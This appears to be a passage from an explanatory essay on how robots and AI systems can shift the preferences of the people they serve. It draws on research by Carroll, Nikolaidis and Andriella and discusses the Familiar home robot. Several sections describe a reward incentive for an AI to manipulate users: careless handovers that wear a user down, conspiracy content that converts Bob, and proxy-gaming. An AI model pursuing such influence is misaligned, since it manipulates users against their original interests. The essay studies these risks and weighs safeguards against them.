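Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) do not separate these two cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function depends on a cognitive state that includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A system counts as influencing the person if this state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

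### Carrying a table with a robot

People often change their behaviour to suit a robot without changing what they want. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) consider a person and a mobile robot, HERB, carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either towards the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because it gives the robot's sensor a view of the exit, but the person may not know this.

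The robot's model of the person has one unknown, the adaptability α, which is the probability that the person switches to the robot's plan at the next step. The model allows five values of α from 0 to 1. If all five start out equally likely, the estimated chance that the person will switch is 50%. Each time the person sticks to their own plan, high values of α become less likely, and the estimate falls to 25% and then to 17% (leaving out a small allowance for random actions). The robot begins by turning the table its own way and switches to the person's plan once the estimate is low enough.

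Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues ran the experiment online with 69 people, as described in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. Participants clicked buttons to turn a simulated table and watched the result on video. If person and robot turned in opposite directions, the table didn't move. The researchers steered participants towards the worse plan by telling them that the table already leaned that way, and left out anyone who still preferred the robot's plan.

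Of the 23 people who worked with the adaptive robot, 13 (57%) ended up following its plan, compared with 6 of the 23 (26%) who worked with a robot that first swapped roles with them to learn their preference (p = 0.036). Participants also found the adaptive robot more trustworthy than one that never gave in (p = 0.048), but they were not significantly more satisfied with it.

These results don't show that anyone's preference shifted. The team recorded what people did, and several who gave in assumed the robot had no room to turn the other way or couldn't move backwards. Their goal throughout was probably to get the table out of the room. The researchers had also encouraged the original preference only minutes earlier, so it was easy to give up.

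In a further experiment with 58 people, those who had refused to adapt in the table task were also less likely to adapt when they met the robot in a hallway. If adaptability is partly a stable trait, a robot that learns which people adapt can also tell which people it can push. Pushing someone to adapt is fine when the robot can see a door that the person can't, but the robot can't use a sensor to establish that a close handover is better than a distant one.

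*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a version with a real arm and a joystick. Participants chose which of two bottles the arm should fetch first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the robot's goal. This simulated the robot having a reason the person might not know, such as the other bottle being heavier. The overview *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) reports that the adaptive robot again achieved better team performance than one that only followed the person, with comparable trust. But since good performance meant reaching the bottle the person had not chosen, the result mostly shows that many people switched to the robot's goal.

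The overview also describes a model in which the person's reward function changes to match the robot's, and the robot may fail on purpose to teach them. Even then, the person's preferences may not have changed. Someone who stops asking for a bottle after watching the arm fail to lift it has learned something about the arm, and may still want the bottle.

### How a robot gains from an easier user

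A robot rewarded for a person's satisfaction over time has an incentive to change what that person wants. Suppose a user rates each month's handovers out of 10. She is particular about distance, so she gives careful handovers 6 and careless ones 3. If the robot is careless for a month, she stops minding and gives every later handover 10. The table compares two plans over two months, with scores that depend on which of her preferences are used.

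| Preferences used for scoring | Careful in both months | Careless in both months |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Current in each month | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Final | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

A robot that adds up ratings as they come in uses the middle row, so it will be careless. It doesn't need any notion of manipulation to learn this. If carelessness sometimes wears people down during training and their ratings then rise, reinforcement learning will favour it.

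Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple problems in which a person can change only once, and permanently. A robot that scores by current preferences and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average satisfaction afterwards is higher than anything the robot could achieve without it.

Planning less far ahead can favour the careful plan, but it can also hide the later harm from bad influence. Over one month, the careful plan beats the careless one by 6 to 3 on current preferences. Final preferences give a worse result, because the careless plan wins by 10 to 6 even over one month. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show how a short horizon hides harm. Clickbait raises engagement today but makes users lose faith in later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

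### Scoring by initial, current or final preferences

Scoring by initial preferences gives the right answer in the handover example, but it goes wrong when a person would outgrow or regret their first preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences urges him to become a poet and keeps urging him afterwards, although each further step is then worth −10 to him. The newcomers to Ingraham and colleagues' exoskeletons are a more ordinary example for robots. A device that kept using their first answers would never have given them the stronger push they came to want.

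Scoring each step by the person's current preferences fails in the case of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one a system shows him is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth 100, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. If the system scores every step by his final preferences instead, Bob's original objection never counts. In a gentler example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content with the diet she had asked it to prevent.

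Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of them scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had without the system. They link it to their 2022 paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. This objective would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have wanted to be a poet anyway.

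Their most cautious proposal allows a plan only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having no system. Among the plans that pass, it then discards any plan if another is better for at least one version of the person and no worse for the others. In the handover example, if having no robot scores 0, both plans pass the first test. The second test leaves only the careful plan, because the particular user scores it 12 and the other plan 6, while the easy-going user she might become scores both 20. In Bob's case, however, doing nothing is the only plan that passes.

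These cases and their numbers are invented, so they show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows exactly how people change. A real robot would have to learn this by observation, and it would get some of its observations by changing people.

### Influence that people welcome

One objection is that this makes influence sound like a fault, when people often seek it out. A patient goes to a therapist to change, and a good teacher gets students interested in things they didn't care about before. Carroll and colleagues accept this point and argue that most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences whether or not anyone intends it, so ignoring the effect would only leave it uncontrolled.

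They also note that changing the story around an example, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose someone scores an evening with friends at 5 and an evening with a companion robot at 3. After a month with the robot, the scores are 4 and 8, which sounds like a loss. Now suppose the first score is for an evening on the sofa and the second is for a long walk that the robot suggested. The scores are identical, but most people would be pleased with the change. No formula that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently.

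Andriella and colleagues propose a test based on more than the scores. Influence can be acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent, and allows informed refusal. It becomes manipulation when it exploits how the user thinks or feels to serve the system's or designer's aims instead of what the user would want on reflection.

### Five risks and the evidence for them

Andriella and colleagues identify manipulation as one of five risks in personalised robots. Their paper draws on earlier research and workshop debates, and the strength of the evidence varies a good deal.

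| Risk | How it could arise | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost autonomy | The robot does so much that the person stops deciding or loses skills | Research on automation and AI in education, and isolated cases with robots |
| Manipulation | The robot uses what it knows about a person to serve its maker's aims | Studies of persuasion and trust; long-term effects are mostly argument |
| Biased user models | The robot falls back on a stereotype, or notices only what fits its first guess | Well documented in other AI systems; extended to robots largely by argument |
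| Dehumanisation | The robot treats a person as a profile to optimise | Argument, as Andriella and colleagues acknowledge |
| Privacy violations | The robot infers someone's health or mood from data they shared for another purpose | Studies in which people disclose freely despite their concerns; much of the harm is argued |

In one case of lost autonomy, an older person in a care home refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. The case shows that strong attachment can happen, but not how common it is or whether the person was worse off.

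Biased models and preference shifts can also reinforce each other. If a rehabilitation robot underestimates a patient and offers only easy exercises, it never sees her manage a hard one. She may come to think of herself as someone who does easy exercises, and her next answers will then support the robot's low estimate of her.

Andriella and colleagues argue that a physical body makes all five risks worse. There is fairly good evidence that a body makes a robot more persuasive. They cite Deng and colleagues' review of 65 studies, which found that people perceive physical robots more favourably than virtual ones and sometimes perform better with them. In healthcare studies, people followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's. Leyzberg and colleagues found that people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from the same kind of tutoring by voice or on a screen.

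The results on trust are mixed. Participants trusted robots more than tablets in the healthcare studies, but other studies found no significant difference between a robot and its virtual counterpart, or between a robot and a smart speaker. In one of these, by Van Maris and colleagues, trust in the robot rose over several sessions. Andriella and colleagues suggest that this may reflect persuasion, but the participants may simply have got used to the robot. None of these studies measured what people wanted before and after the interaction, and a person can follow a robot's instructions without changing their preferences.

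### A companion that encourages better habits

The Familiar is a furry, four-legged home robot that Colin Angle, a co-founder of iRobot, unveiled in May 2026. According to Fox News, his company, Familiar Machines & Magic, designed it to learn a household's routines, read faces and voices, and support healthier habits. It doesn't talk, but it may tap someone with a paw to remind them to move. Banino (2026) reports in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* that the makers expect to start selling it in 2027, so this description still relies on the company's claims.

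Ira Renfrew, another co-founder, told Banino that if someone has been settled and disengaged for a long time, the robot will come over and invite them to get up, go outside or engage with it. The person may want that help, but the invitation is also an attempt to change their habits, and it comes from a machine that can detect when they are stressed and is designed to be hard to resent.

Suppose the owner asks in the morning for help spending less time on her phone, but at ten in the evening wants to be left alone with it. If the robot nudges her to put the phone down, it overrides what she wants at that moment, but if it leaves her alone, it doesn't give her the help she asked for. The cautious rule from Carroll and colleagues would forbid the nudge if even one version of her, such as the one in the evening, would rather have no robot than one that nudges.

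Andriella and colleagues' test is more useful here. The nudge serves a goal she chose, and she can ignore the robot's paw. Transparency is the weak point, because a robot that communicates by nuzzling can't easily explain why it has come over. A reproachful look would also make it harder for her to refuse. Andriella and colleagues recommend restricting emotional appeals unless users or other key stakeholders have explicitly allowed them.

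Renfrew says he measures success by whether owners end up more connected to their lives rather than more attached to the machine, and that the company has no business model that profits from the time they spend with it. This removes one motive for manipulation. But connection to one's life is hard to measure, so any reward would need a proxy. If the proxy were how often an owner gets up from the sofa, the robot could score well by getting her up every half hour to stroke it.

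### Settings, consent and reset

Visible settings are the most useful of the proposed safeguards. Andriella and colleagues want users to be able to see what the robot has inferred about them, ask why it did something, and adjust how much it senses and does in each situation. The owner of a Familiar could then allow nudges about her phone but not her diet, and none after ten. Such settings let her decide the goal and make it easier to notice when the robot is influencing her without telling her. They protect her less against slow change, because after a year she will choose them based on whatever preferences the robot has helped to form.

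Consent has the same problem, and a second one. People typically agree to a camera or a microphone without knowing what the system will infer from the recordings. A maker can fix that by describing the inferences. The timing is harder to fix, because people who consent on the first day haven't yet changed, and by the time they are asked again a year later, they have. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining a system on fresh answers, since Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories once he believes them.

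A reset deletes the robot's model of the person, which helps with privacy and with biased models. Storing data on the robot, as Familiar Machines & Magic says it does, should make a reset simpler. But a reset doesn't undo changes in what the person wants. If the user in the two-month example reset her robot, it would ask about her preferences again, and she would tell it that every handover deserves a 10. Someone who has come to rely on a robot's decisions may also be worse off when it suddenly stops making them. For this reason, Andriella and colleagues want makers to help users rebuild their independence before withdrawing a robot.

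A maker could go further and have the coaching stop automatically, then let the owner decide after a few weeks without it whether to renew. During the break she could compare her evenings with the goal she originally set, without the robot influencing her judgment. She might still renew because her preferences had changed in a way she would once have objected to, but she would at least have considered her original goal before deciding.
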